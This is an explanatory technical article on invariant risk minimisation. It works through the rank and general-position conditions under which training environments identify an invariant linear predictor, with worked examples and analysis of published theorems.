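# When training environments identify an invariant representation: rank, general position and out-of-distribution guarantees

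## What is an invariant representation, and what would it mean to identify one?

Machine-learning models are often used on data that differ from their training data. A model trained on X-rays from two hospitals, for example, may be less accurate at a third with different scanners and patients. Research on out-of-distribution generalisation studies this problem. Engineers usually pool and shuffle their data before training, on the assumption that future data will come from the same mixture. One line of research instead keeps the sources separate during training and looks for an invariant representation. A model's representation is the set of features it computes from its input, and it is invariant if the relation between those features and the label is the same in every source. Identifying an invariant representation means showing that no other representation passes this test on the training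 data but fails on data from other sources.

The usual example comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A classifier learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on pasture and most camels in desert. It learns the landscape instead of the animals, so it fails on cows on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference is a hint that the link between cows and grass is unreliable.

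### Environments and out-of-distribution risk

Each source of data is an environment, with its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. Countries, hospitals, years and experimental interventions can all serve. The risk Rᵉ(f) of a predictor f is its expected loss in environment e. Engineers have data from m training environments, but they care about a larger set, which contains every environment they consider possible. The out-of-distribution (OOD) risk is the largest risk in that set:

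OOD risk of f = maximum of Rᵉ(f) over all possible environments e

In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) defends taking the maximum over environments rather than an average because an average would need a probability for every environment, which people can rarely supply. He also notes a drawback: the hardest environment dominates, so two predictors that tie there count as equal even if one of them does worse in an easy environment. If new environments are drawn from the same distribution as the training ones, only the average matters and nothing else is known, he considers ordinary pooled training essentially the best available method. Invariance is meant for new environments that lie well outside the range of the old ones.

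### A worked example

Example 1 of Arjovsky and colleagues has two input variables, one a cause of the label and the other an effect of it:

X₁ ← Gaussian(0, σ²),  Y ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, σ²),  X₂ ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The set of all environments is much larger and allows any noise variance for Y within a finite range and any change to the equations for X₁ and X₂, such as fixing X₂ at a million. Least-squares regression of Y on different choices of input gives the following.

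| Inputs used | Coefficients at σ² = 10 | Coefficients at σ² = 20 | Mean squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |
| none | – | – | 20 and 40 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same coefficient in both environments. It is far less accurate than the regressions that include X₂, because X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1, while Y differs from X₁ by noise of variance 10 or 20. In the regression on both inputs, the coefficients are 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂, so the weight on X₂, which is an effect of Y, increases as Y gets noisier.

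Pooling the training data does not help. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average training loss over the pooled data, gives the same predictor here as training on a single environment with σ² = 15, because every variance and covariance in the example is a linear function of σ². The predictor's coefficients are 0.0625 on X₁ and 0.9375 on X₂, and its errors in the two training environments are 0.92 and 0.96. In the environment where X₂ is always a million, it predicts a Y of about 937,500.

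A more cautious engineer might instead minimise the larger of the two training risks. The error of any fixed linear predictor can only grow with σ², so the environment with σ² = 20 is always the worst. The solution is therefore the fit for that environment, which puts a weight of 0.952 on X₂, more than pooling does. Subtracting the variance of Y from each environment's risk, a common correction that stops noisy environments from dominating, moves the solution to the fit for the other environment, where the weight is still 0.909. More generally, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the solution of such a worst-case problem is a stationary point of some weighted sum of the training risks. In Example 1, minimising any such sum puts a weight between 0.909 and 0.952 on X₂.

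These methods interpolate between the training environments, but the set of all environments includes ones far outside that range. Since X₂ can be arbitrarily large in a new environment, any nonzero weight on it makes the OOD risk infinite. So does any coefficient on X₁ other than 1. Ŷ = X₁ is therefore the only linear predictor with finite OOD risk.

### The invariance condition

To turn the example into a method, split the predictor in two. A representation Φ maps the input to features, and a head w maps the features to a prediction, so that the whole predictor is w∘Φ. An invariant predictor across a set of environments is a representation together with one head that is optimal on top of it in every environment of the set. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for the most accurate predictor of this kind:

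minimise the sum of Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over the training environments, choosing Φ and w,
subject to: in every training environment e, no other head on top of Φ has a lower risk than w

Example 1 is small enough to solve by hand. Take any linear predictor aX₁ + bX₂ and treat it as a single feature. If its head was optimal, rescaling the prediction cannot improve it, and for squared error this requires

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0

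in each environment. One environment leaves a whole ellipse of solutions. With two values of σ², subtracting one equation from the other shows that the bracket must be zero, hence b = 0, and then a is 0 or 1. So two environments leave two candidates, Ŷ = X₁ and Ŷ = 0. Their summed training errors are 30 and 60, and IRM selects X₁. The pooled fit had a summed error of about 1.9, which gives an idea of how much training accuracy the constraint can cost.

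The constraint is awkward for larger problems because each environment adds an optimisation problem inside the main one. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a gradient penalty, IRMv1.

There is an equivalent way to state the condition, which is often easier to check. Under squared error or cross-entropy, the best prediction at a feature value h depends only on the average label among inputs with that value. A representation therefore has a single optimal head exactly when

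E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in any two environments, for every h that occurs in both.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives the proof, which allows any function as a head. If only linear heads are allowed, the optimal head has to do at least as well as only the other linear heads, so more representations pass.

The condition applies only to feature values that occur in both environments, which is the overlap between the supports of Φ(X), the sets of feature values that each environment can produce. Suppose that each country's photographs carry a date stamp in a national format and that Φ retains the stamp. Then no feature value occurs in both countries, so the condition holds trivially. A single head can contain a separate rule for each country, with no limit on how much each rule uses the background, and still count as an invariant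 predictor under the definition. Example 1 avoids this problem because Gaussian variables can take any value in either environment.

A representation that carries no information about the input can also satisfy the invariance condition. If Φ(x) = 0 for every input, the condition requires only that the average label be the same in every environment, and in Example 1 that average is always zero. With linear heads, even this requirement disappears, because every head outputs zero and so all heads have the same loss. Invariance alone is therefore a weak condition, and the training loss in the IRM objective has to rule out this representation.

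Other methods require stronger forms of invariance. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, distinguish IRM's condition on the mean of Y given Φ(X) from two others: that the whole distribution of Y given Φ(X) stay fixed, and that the distribution of Φ(X) stay fixed. In Example 1, X₁ fails both. Its variance rises from 10 to 20, and so does the variance of Y given X₁, which is why invariant causal prediction, an older method that compares the residuals, would reject it.

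### Invariant on which environments?

Engineers want the condition to hold on all environments, but they can check it only on the training environments. Kamath and colleagues note that a predictor that is invariant on all environments is also invariant on any subset of them. The converse fails if even one environment in the larger set is unrelated to the rest.

It can also fail in a version of Example 1 where the noise in Y has variance 10 in both training environments and only the variance of X₁ differs, 10 in one and 20 in the other. Regression on both inputs gives coefficients of 0.091 and 0.909 in each environment, because the best prediction of Y from X₁ and X₂ does not depend on how widely X₁ varies. The pair (X₁, X₂) is therefore invariant on the training environments, and its error is 0.91, against 10 for X₁ alone. IRM selects the pair, but its OOD risk is infinite. Adding a hundred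 more environments that differ only in the variance of X₁ would not help, since the relation between Y and X₂ would be the same in all of them.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this type for a linear Gaussian model. Environments in this model differ only in how the label shifts the spurious features, which are those whose relation to the label can vary. If the shift is the same in every training environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant features.

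Arjovsky bounds the risk in new environments. Suppose that the loss is at most C, that the training loss is at most δ₁ at every feature value, and that the distribution of Y given the features differs by at most δ₂, in total variation distance, between any two possible environments. Then the risk in any new environment is at most δ₁ + Cδ₂. Training data provide evidence about δ₁ but no direct information about δ₂, which concerns environments nobody has sampled. Arjovsky calls the condition on δ₂ unverifiable without assumptions.

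He names two conditions. An invariant relation must exist, and the training environments must be numerous and varied enough to reveal which relations are not invariant. The first condition may fail when the environment affects the label directly. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) studies this case, and uses pneumonia diagnosis across hospitals as its example of learning from several environments. If hospitals differ in how readily they diagnose pneumonia from the same image, few features may have a fixed relation to the diagnosis.

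### What counts as identifying the answer

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) builds on a general definition in which a representation is identifiable if unlimited data determine it up to some class of simple transformations, such as rotations. The paper then separates two claims that earlier work tended to treat as one, that repeated training arrives at the same representation each time and that this representation matches the real factors behind the data. The distinction matters here because in the altered Example 1, every exact solution of IRM gives the same wrong predictor. For OOD guarantees, identifiability has to mean that the full training distributions rule out every answer except the correct one and alternatives that do no harm in new environments.

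Anyone can rotate or rescale the features and undo the change in the head without affecting the predictions, so harmless alternatives to a representation always exist. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, describes a more serious ambiguity. Appending extra information to the features and giving it zero weight in the head leaves the predictor unchanged, but the representation loses invariance, minimality or another desired property. The IRM constraint rules out some of these additions. In the original Example 1, it rules out appending X₂ to X₁ with zero weight, because zero weight is not optimal. It still allows appending pure noise, which does not harm prediction when data are unlimited. It is therefore safer to claim that the training environments identify the predictor w∘Φ than that they identify Φ.

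Identifiability assumes perfect knowledge of the training distributions. Whether finite samples suffice and whether any practical algorithm finds the representation are separate questions. Sampling error slightly changes every correlation, and Kamath and colleagues observe that very probably no predictor will then satisfy the constraint exactly.

*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the training distributions can determine a solution that is still hard to compute. The paper considers the linear problem of finding a set of input variables whose regression coefficients are the same in every environment. Under a suitable condition, the training distributions determine the solution, and exhaustive search needs about as many samples to estimate it as ordinary regression would.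 But even under that condition, with only two environments and exact covariances, deciding whether any such set with non-zero coefficients exists is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this in general in time polynomial in the number of variables.

### The linear latent model

In Example 1 the invariant feature is one of the observed variables. In a photograph it is not: no fixed pixel means "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues therefore prove their main theorem in a model where the observed input mixes hidden features:

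Y = γ·Z₁ + ε,  X = S(Z₁, Z₂)

Z₁ contains the invariant features and Z₂ the spurious ones. The weights γ and the mixing matrix S are the same in every environment. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. Z₂ may correlate with both Z₁ and ε, and these correlations can differ between environments, so using Z₂ can improve predictions in training but make them worse in new environments. The model also requires that some linear map recover Z₁ from X, so that the mixing does not destroy the information in Z₁.

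| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Example 1 |
|---|---|---|
| d | dimension of the input X | 2 |
| m | number of training environments | 2 |
| c | number of invariant features, in Z₁ | 1 |
| q | number of spurious features, in Z₂ | 1 |
| r | rank of Φ: how many independent input directions it keeps | 1 if Φ keeps only X₁ |

Selecting among the observed variables is useless when they are mixed. If we replace the inputs of Example 1 with X₁ + X₂ and X₁ − X₂, regression on either one or on both gives coefficients that change with σ², so no subset passes. But a linear representation can recover X₁ by taking half the sum of the two new inputs.

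Rosenfeld and colleagues use a similar model for classification. The label is +1 or −1, and the features are Gaussian with means that change sign with the label. The c invariant features have the same mean and variance in every environment, while the mean and variance of the q spurious features, which they call environmental, can vary. The observed input is an injective function of all the features, which is a matrix in the linear case. Their target, the "optimal invariant predictor", must recover every invariant feature and use the best head for them, so their definition excludes the empty representation.

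A predictor does not determine the rank r of its representation. In the linear latent model, the predictor γ·Z₁ can come from a representation of rank c that retains all the invariant features, or from one of rank 1 that retains only their weighted sum. The predictions are identical, but the general-position theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires different numbers of training environments in the two cases.

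## What do the rank and general-position conditions guarantee?

The main positive result for the linear latent model is Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues. It gives conditions under which a linear representation that satisfies the invariance condition on the training environments must yield the correct predictor, γ·Z₁. These conditions involve the representation's rank, the number of training environments and how much those environments differ. A high-rank representation needs only a few environments, while one that keeps a single direction needs about twice as many environments as there are input dimensions.

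### The general-position assumption

Some matrix S̃ recovers Z₁ from X, so the correct predictor is a linear function of the input, v₀·X with v₀ = S̃ᵀγ, and Y = v₀·X + ε. For each environment e, let Σᵉ = Eᵉ[XXᵀ] be the d × d matrix of second moments, and let Eᵉ[Xε] be the vector of average products of the inputs with the noise ε. If Eᵉ[Xε] is not zero, some input helps to predict the noise in that environment, and a model that minimises training error will use it.

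Assumption 8 of the same paper defines how diverse the environments have to be. The m training environments lie in linear general position of degree r, where r is a positive whole number, if

m > d − r + d/r

and if, for every non-zero vector x with d entries,

dim span { Σᵉx − Eᵉ[Xε], over all training environments e } > d − r.

The vector x is the error in a candidate predictor v, that is, x = v − v₀. Each environment then contributes one vector, and "dim span" is the number of independent directions among these m vectors. With Y = v₀·X + ε, the vector for environment e works out as Eᵉ[X(v·X − Y)], the average product of the inputs with the candidate's prediction error. It is half the gradient of the squared-error risk at v. Call it gᵉ(v). (Arjovsky and colleagues write qₑ, but q already stands for the number of spurious features.)

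General position of degree r therefore means that, for every wrong linear predictor, the vectors gᵉ(v) span more than d − r dimensions. Copies of a single environment do not satisfy this condition for any r below d, because their vectors are identical. The condition does not apply to the correct predictor, where x = 0.

The bound on m comes from counting equations. Suppose that for some wrong v all m vectors fit into a subspace of d − r dimensions. The first d − r vectors can define that subspace. Each of the other m − (d − r) vectors must also lie in it, which imposes r equations. Since v has only d coordinates, there are more equations than unknowns when r(m − d + r) is greater than d, and usually no solution exists. Solving for m gives the bound. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the exceptions have measure zero.

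### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 9 takes a d × d matrix Φ of rank r > 0 with a linear head w, so that the predictor is v = Φᵀw. If at least d − r + d/r training environments lie in linear general position of degree r, then

ΦΣᵉΦᵀw = ΦEᵉ[XY]

holds in every training environment if and only if Φ and w form an invariant predictor across all possible environments. The equation is the usual condition for a least-squares fit. It holds exactly when no other linear head on Φ has a lower squared error in environment e.

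In the theorem, the number of environments must be "at least" the bound, but in Assumption 8 it must be "more than" the bound. Arjovsky repeats the mismatch in his thesis. The strict version is correct. For a representation of full rank, r = d, the bound equals 1, so under "at least" the guarantee would cover ordinary regression on a single dataset, where the least-squares fit always satisfies the equation, whether or not it uses spurious features. Under the strict version, a full-rank representation needs two environments. The theorem still holds despite its looser wording, because the definition of general position already includes the strict count.

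The proof is short. Substituting Y = v₀·X + ε into the equation and moving everything to one side gives

Φgᵉ(v) = 0, with gᵉ(v) = Σᵉ(v − v₀) − Eᵉ[Xε].

Therefore, in every training environment, gᵉ(v) lies in the null space of Φ, the set of vectors that Φ maps to zero. A d × d matrix of rank r has a null space of d − r dimensions. If the predictor were wrong (v ≠ v₀), general position would make the vectors gᵉ(v) span more than d − r dimensions, so they could not all lie in the null space. Hence v must equal v₀.

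Intuitively, a linear head is optimal only if its errors are uncorrelated with the features it receives. A wrong predictor's errors correlate with the input in many directions, which differ between environments. Φ would have to discard all of these directions, which is impossible if it discards only a few.

The proof requires a linear model with additive noise. Kamath and colleagues point out that a binary label produced by randomly flipping a sign does not fit this model. The proof does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph or a particular kind of intervention, all of which the corresponding theorem for invariant causal prediction requires.

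The proof establishes only that the predictor is correct, which is weaker than the theorem as worded. Suppose that Z₂ is uncorrelated with the noise in two training environments, both with invertible Σᵉ. A representation that keeps the whole input then satisfies the theorem's conditions, because the least-squares fit is v₀ in both environments and they lie in general position of degree d. In a new environment where Z₂ is an effect of Y, the best head on the same features would use Z₂, so the representation is no longer invariant. The predictor v₀ still works there because it gives Z₂ no weight.

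Only the predictor matters for the OOD risk. In any environment, the squared error of v₀ is the variance of ε. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) restates the theorem with an upper limit on that variance, so the OOD risk of v₀ is at most this limit. No predictor can do better if, in one possible environment, the noise has the maximum variance and is independent of all the features.

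The same paper shows that the guarantee extends to inputs far from the training data. General position restricts only Σᵉ and Eᵉ[Xε], and bounded variables can have any positive definite second-moment matrix. A vector with independent entries uniform between −√3 and √3 has the identity as its second-moment matrix, and multiplying the vector by a matrix B changes this to BBᵀ, so B can be chosen to give the required matrix. All the training inputs can therefore come from a bounded region while new environments lie anywhere outside it. The guarantee still holds there because a linear rule learned in one region determines the predictions everywhere.

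### How many environments each rank requires

With d = 10 inputs, the strict bound gives the following numbers.

| Rank r | Directions discarded, d − r | d − r + d/r | Smallest m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.11 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| 1 | 9 | 19 | 20 |

Arjovsky and colleagues find it encouraging that higher ranks need fewer environments, because such representations destroy less information. The benefit depends on how many directions the representation must discard. If d = c + q and Φ keeps exactly the invariant features, then r = c and the bound becomes q + 1 + q/c. Rosenfeld and colleagues give it as q + q/c, which is one too low. Nine invariant features and one spurious feature need three environments, while one invariant feature and nine spurious ones need 20.

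When d is much larger than m there is a simpler rule. Let k = d − r be the number of discarded directions. The bound is then

m > k + 1 + k/(d − k),

and the last term is below 1 as long as k is less than half of d. The smallest whole number that satisfies the inequality is k + 2. So m environments can certify a representation that discards at most m − 2 directions. At half of d and above, the requirement grows faster, which is why rank 5 in the table needs eight environments instead of seven.

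With 1,000 input dimensions and ten environments, the representation Φ has to keep at least 992 independent directions, so it can discard at most eight. With the same number of environments, the limit is still eight for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, where d is 150,528. The background of a photograph probably affects far more than eight directions in pixel space.

There is also a version of the theorem for readers who do not know the rank in advance. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues state that more than 2d environments in general position are enough for any representation of non-zero rank. The reason is that general position of degree 1 makes the vectors gᵉ(v) span all d dimensions at every wrong predictor, which is more than any higher degree demands. (The strict bound for r = 1 is 2d − 1, so exactly 2d environments already suffice.)

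### One predictor, many ranks

It is awkward to apply a condition on rank when the same predictor can come from representations of different ranks. Theorem 4 of Arjovsky and colleagues settles which ranks are available. It covers any convex, differentiable risk, including squared error. A vector v equals Φᵀw, for some Φ and some head w that is optimal on Φ in every environment, if and only if

v · ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 in every environment e.

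The vector v must be orthogonal to the risk gradient ∇Rᵉ(v) in every environment e. The matrices Φ that produce v in this way are exactly those whose null space is orthogonal to v and contains all these gradients.

The proof uses the derivative of the risk with respect to the head, which is Φ∇Rᵉ(v). This is zero in every environment when the head is optimal, so every gradient lies in the null space of Φ, and v · ∇Rᵉ(v) = w · Φ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0. Conversely, if v is orthogonal to all the gradients, any subspace that contains them and is orthogonal to v can serve as the null space of Φ. Then v = Φᵀw for some head w, the derivative with respect to the head is zero, and w is optimal because the risk is convex.

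The choice of null space determines the representation's rank. The smallest possible null space is the span of the gradients. If this span has dimension s, the representation has rank d − s, the highest possible. The largest null space contains every vector orthogonal to v and gives a representation of rank 1, whose only feature is the prediction itself. Every rank in between is also possible.

IRMv1 relies on this freedom. It fixes the head at the number 1 and treats Φ as the whole predictor, so it searches among representations of rank 1. Kamath and colleagues confirm that this restriction excludes no invariant predictors, because linear heads of any dimension allow exactly the same set as a single scalar. The invariance constraint with linear heads therefore does not favour one rank over another.

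The constraint also leaves many solutions when environments are few. Under squared error, each environment's orthogonality condition describes an ellipsoid in d-dimensional space that passes through zero, v₀ and the least-squares fit for that environment. This is why a single environment left an ellipse of solutions in Example 1. The ellipsoids from m environments typically meet in a set of dimension d − m, so ten inputs and three environments leave a seven-dimensional family of invariant predictors.

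A typical member of this family has three independent gradients, so its highest available rank is 7. The bound for rank 7 is about 4.4, so Theorem 9 requires at least five environments and cannot exclude the predictor with only three. The highest available rank may also fail to distinguish this predictor from the correct one, v₀, which has three independent gradients and a highest rank of 7 too if there are at least three spurious features and their correlations with the noise vary independently.

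### A check on the gradients

Neither theorem states the following test, but it follows from the two together. Take a linear predictor v that satisfies the orthogonality condition, compute its risk gradient in each training environment, and let s be the dimension of their span. By Theorem 4, v has a representation of rank d − s. By Theorem 9, v is then correct if

m > s + d/(d − s)

and the environments lie in general position of degree d − s. Because d/(d − s) is never below 1, the inequality requires s ≤ m − 2. The m gradients must therefore satisfy at least two independent linear relations. With three environments and more than two inputs, for instance, the test is whether all three gradients lie on a single line through the origin.

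Linear dependence is thus a necessary part of the certificate, and the natural next question is when the correct predictor has it. The prediction error of v₀ is −ε, so its gradient in environment e is −2Eᵉ[Xε]. The noise has mean zero and is independent of Z₁, hence the average product of Z₁ with ε is zero, and only the spurious features contribute:

∇Rᵉ(v₀) = −2Eᵉ[Xε] = −2S(0, Eᵉ[Z₂ε]).

All the gradients at v₀ lie in the subspace that S assigns to the spurious features, which has at most q dimensions. Having m ≥ q + 2 environments therefore guarantees enough dependence among the gradients, although the full bound can require more environments.

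Fewer environments can satisfy the count if the spurious correlations change only in strength. Suppose that the vector Eᵉ[Z₂ε] points in the same direction in every environment and varies only in length. Then s = 1, and with d > 2 three environments satisfy the count however large q is. General position is a separate requirement, which here depends on how the matrices Σᵉ vary. It fails if Σᵉ is the same matrix Σ in all three environments. A predictor whose error x is proportional to Σ⁻¹Eᵉ[Xε] then has gradients on the same line as those of v₀, so the test cannot distinguish the two.

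The favourable case is when the second moments of the inputs change in many ways between environments, while the inputs' correlation with the noise stays within a few directions. I don't expect this to be common, because the spurious features affect both quantities, so a change in their behaviour will often change both.

### The check on Example 1

For the correct predictor in Example 1, Ŷ = X₁, the vector Eᵉ[Xε] is (0, 10) in one environment and (0, 20) in the other. Both gradients lie on one line, so s = 1 and the highest available rank is 1. With d = 2, rank 1 requires at least four environments, because the number must exceed the bound of 3. The example has only two, so the check is inconclusive, even though IRM finds the correct predictor.

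Example 1 fails general position of degree 1 however many values of σ² are added. The predictor that always outputs zero has gradient −2Eᵉ[XY], and Eᵉ[XY] is (σ², 2σ²), so its gradients also lie on a single line. By Theorem 4, the zero predictor must then have an invariant representation of rank 1. The feature 2X₁ − X₂ is such a representation. It is uncorrelated with Y in every environment, so the best linear head on it is zero. General position of degree 1 would rule this out.

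IRM succeeds anyway because it uses two constraints that the proof of Theorem 9 does not use. The orthogonality condition leaves only X₁ and zero, and the training loss selects between them. General position is a sufficient condition that excludes every false invariant predictor of a given rank, including harmless ones that the training loss would reject.

The altered version of Example 1, in which only the variance of X₁ differs between environments, shows a more serious failure. The regression on both inputs is the exact least-squares fit in each environment, so both gradients are zero and s = 0. This predictor is wrong, even though two environments satisfy the count by exceeding the bound of 1 for a full-rank representation. The span condition fails because, for degree 2, it requires that no wrong predictor have zero gradients in both environments.

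Training data can sometimes reveal that general position fails. The gradients at any v are observable, and if two different predictors both have gradients that span at most d − r dimensions, at least one of them is wrong and general position of degree r does not hold. But finding only one such predictor does not prove that general position holds. In the altered example, the only predictor with zero gradients in both environments is the wrong one. An engineer who wants to rely on the certificate therefore has to assume general position on grounds other than the training data.

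### Does the IRM objective select a high rank?

Rosenfeld and colleagues object that no result connects the rank of Φ to the objective that IRM minimises. In their view, the theorem motivates the objective but guarantees nothing about its solution. Theorem 4 supports them on this point. The training loss and the orthogonality condition depend only on v, so for a given predictor the objective is the same whether the representation has rank 1 or rank d − s. Among different predictors, minimising the objective selects the one with the lowest training loss, which may not have a high available rank.

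The gradient check partly answers the objection because it lets an engineer compute the rank after training, even if the algorithm searched only over representations of rank 1. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly remark that generalisation depends on whether a high-rank decomposition exists, not on whether the search used one. If the solution passes the check and general position holds, it is correct.

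The check cannot make IRM return such a solution. One could add a rank constraint to the objective and search only for invariant predictors with s ≤ m − 2. Under general position, with d much larger than m, the correct predictor would then be the only possible solution. But if its gradients span more than m − 2 dimensions, there would be no solution. That is likely whenever the spurious features are numerous and vary independently, so the constrained search would often return no predictor instead of a wrong one, which would be an improvement for some applications.

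The objection matters when there are fewer than 2d environments, because the theorem then covers only some of the representations that the IRM constraint allows. With 2d environments in general position of degree 1, the objection no longer applies, because every invariant predictor with a non-zero representation is correct and IRM selects it over the zero predictor as long as Z₁ helps to predict the label.

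Rosenfeld and colleagues also criticise the size of the bound. If images occupy a low-dimensional set inside a very high-dimensional pixel space, d is much larger than c + q. A useful Φ then has low rank compared with d, and the theorem requires on the order of d environments. In an exactly linear model, the inputs lie in a subspace of at most c + q dimensions, so projecting onto it reduces d to c + q or less without losing information. Real images are unlikely to lie in such a low-dimensional subspace, so the criticism still applies to them. Even with d = c + q, the bound is higher than the q + 1 environments that Rosenfeld and colleagues prove sufficient in their classification model.

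Arjovsky and colleagues call Theorem 9 pessimistic. Their synthetic experiments have three training environments and two blocks of ten inputs, one invariant and one spurious. For a representation that keeps just the ten invariant inputs, the theorem requires 13 environments. IRM still estimated the weights on both blocks more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight variants of the problem, some of which included a hidden confounder. This comparison doesn't establish exact recovery, but it suggests that the theorem often requires more environments than IRM needs.

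The check is hard to use in practice because the dimension of a span doesn't show how close vectors are to being linearly dependent. Three gradients that lie on one line in the true distributions will almost never do so in a finite sample, so the computed s will usually be as large as m or d allows. An engineer would have to decide how close the gradients must be to dependent to count as dependent. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem with a version of general position that includes a margin. The vectors gᵉ(v) form the columns of a matrix Q, and the smallest eigenvalue of QQᵀ must stay above a fixed positive number whenever the squared distance between v and v₀ is at least ε.

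This is a quantitative form of the degree-1 condition, which requires the vectors to span all d dimensions by a clear margin. Under further assumptions, including bounded data, a predictor that approximately satisfies the invariance constraint then lies within √ε of v₀. This version still needs at least d environments, because fewer than d vectors cannot span d dimensions.

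## How realistic is the general-position assumption?

Training data cannot confirm general position, so an engineer who relies on Theorem 9 needs another reason to believe the assumption holds. Arjovsky and colleagues give one in their Theorem 10, which shows that only exceptional second-moment matrices violate it, and Ahuja and colleagues call it a mild condition. The argument works when the matrices can vary freely between environments, but real environments often share structure that prevents this. With finite data, a near-violation can also be as harmful as an exact one.

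### Why violations have measure zero

According to Theorem 10, if m > d − r + d/r, then for any fixed values of the vectors Eᵉ[Xε], general position of degree r holds for all lists of m positive semi-definite d × d matrices Σ¹, …, Σᵐ except a set of measure zero. If the matrices were drawn from a probability distribution with a density, general position would therefore hold with probability one.

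The proof makes the earlier count of equations precise. The vectors gᵉ(v) form the rows of an m × d matrix G(x), where x = v − v₀ is the error in the predictor. Each entry of G(x) is a linear function of x plus a constant, so the matrices G(x) for non-zero x form a set of at most d dimensions. General position fails if any matrix in this set has rank d − r or less.

Low-rank matrices are rare because their entries must satisfy many equations. A matrix of rank k has k independent rows, and each of the other m − k rows must lie in their span, which imposes d − k equations per row. This gives (m − k)(d − k) independent equations in total, which is the codimension of the set of rank-k matrices. If the codimension is greater than d, the set of matrices G(x) usually contains none of them, just as two lines in three-dimensional space usually do not intersect.

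Arjovsky and colleagues use Thom's transversality theorem to prove that the general-position assumption usually holds. The theorem applies if small changes to the matrices Σᵉ can move G(x) in every direction. They can, because for any non-zero x and any vector C there is a symmetric matrix D with Dx = C.

The printed proof treats only ranks k < d − r, but general position requires a rank above d − r, so the proof must also exclude k = d − r. This is the hardest case because the codimension, (m − k)(d − k), gets smaller as k increases. At k = d − r it equals r(m − d + r), which is greater than d whenever m satisfies the strict bound in Assumption 8. The same count therefore covers the missing case, and the theorem holds as stated.

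When r = d (full rank), the only forbidden matrix is the zero matrix. With two environments, its codimension is 2d, and the assumption fails only if the least-squares fits in the two environments are the same.

### Inputs confined to a subspace

Theorem 10 gives no guarantee for environments whose moment matrices all belong to a set of measure zero, such as the set of singular matrices. Moment matrices are singular whenever the inputs lie in a subspace of fewer than d dimensions, for example because some pixels are black in every image or one input is the sum of two others.

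Let x be a non-zero vector orthogonal to that subspace. Then v₀ + x makes the same prediction as v₀ on every input, so it has the same gradients in every environment. If these gradients span s dimensions, general position fails for every degree up to d − s. The correct predictor is limited to ranks from 1 to d − s, so Theorem 9 cannot certify it, however many environments there are.

Projecting the inputs onto the subspace solves the problem if future inputs also lie in it. If a pixel that is black in every training image is not black in a new environment, v₀ and v₀ + x make different predictions there, and the training images give no reason to prefer either.

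Ahuja and colleagues remark that their proof also covers a mixing matrix S that is not invertible, provided that Z₁ can still be recovered. This is of little use for their regression result if S has rank below d. General position of degree 1 requires the vectors gᵉ(v) to span all d dimensions, but they all lie in the column space of S, which has fewer. The data must therefore be projected to a lower dimension before the result can apply.

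### Invariant features with a fixed distribution

A less obvious violation occurs when the environments differ only in their spurious features. Suppose, for instance, that patients are alike in every hospital while the scanners differ. To keep the algebra simple, let S be the identity, so that X = (Z₁, Z₂) and d = c + q. Let Z₁ have the same distribution in every environment, with an invertible second-moment matrix A, and let it be uncorrelated with Z₂ (all variables have mean zero). Write Bᵉ for the second-moment matrix of Z₂ and bᵉ for Eᵉ[Z₂ε]. If the errors in the weights on Z₁ and Z₂ are x₁ and x₂, then

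gᵉ(v) = (Ax₁, Bᵉx₂ − bᵉ).

A predictor with wrong weights on the invariant features and none on the spurious ones has x = (x₁, 0), and its vectors are (Ax₁, −bᵉ). The first c coordinates are the same in every environment, so the vectors span at most q + 1 dimensions however many environments there are. General position of degree 1 requires them to span c + q dimensions, so it fails for every m when there are two or more invariant features.

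Some of these wrong predictors also satisfy the invariance constraint. With u = γ + x₁ for the weights on Z₁, the orthogonality condition becomes

u · A(u − γ) = 0,

which is the same equation in every environment. Its solutions form an ellipsoid of dimension c − 1 that passes through zero and γ, and extra environments do not remove any of them.

For example, if there are two uncorrelated invariant features with variance 1 and γ = (1, 1), one solution is u = (1, 0), which uses only the first feature. Its squared error is the noise variance plus 1, compared with the noise variance alone for γ. It puts no weight on the spurious features, and it remains invariant in any new environment where Z₁ has the same distribution. If the two features had a correlation of 0.5 in a new environment, the best coefficient on the first feature alone would become 1.5. Solutions of this kind use only part of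 the information in Z₁, but they are not a problem for IRM because γ always has a lower loss.

Errors in the spurious weights also violate general position. For x = (0, x₂), the first c coordinates of gᵉ(v) are zero, so these vectors span at most q dimensions. General position therefore fails for every degree up to c, even if c = 1. If the vectors bᵉ span all q dimensions, ranks up to c are again the only ones available to the correct predictor.

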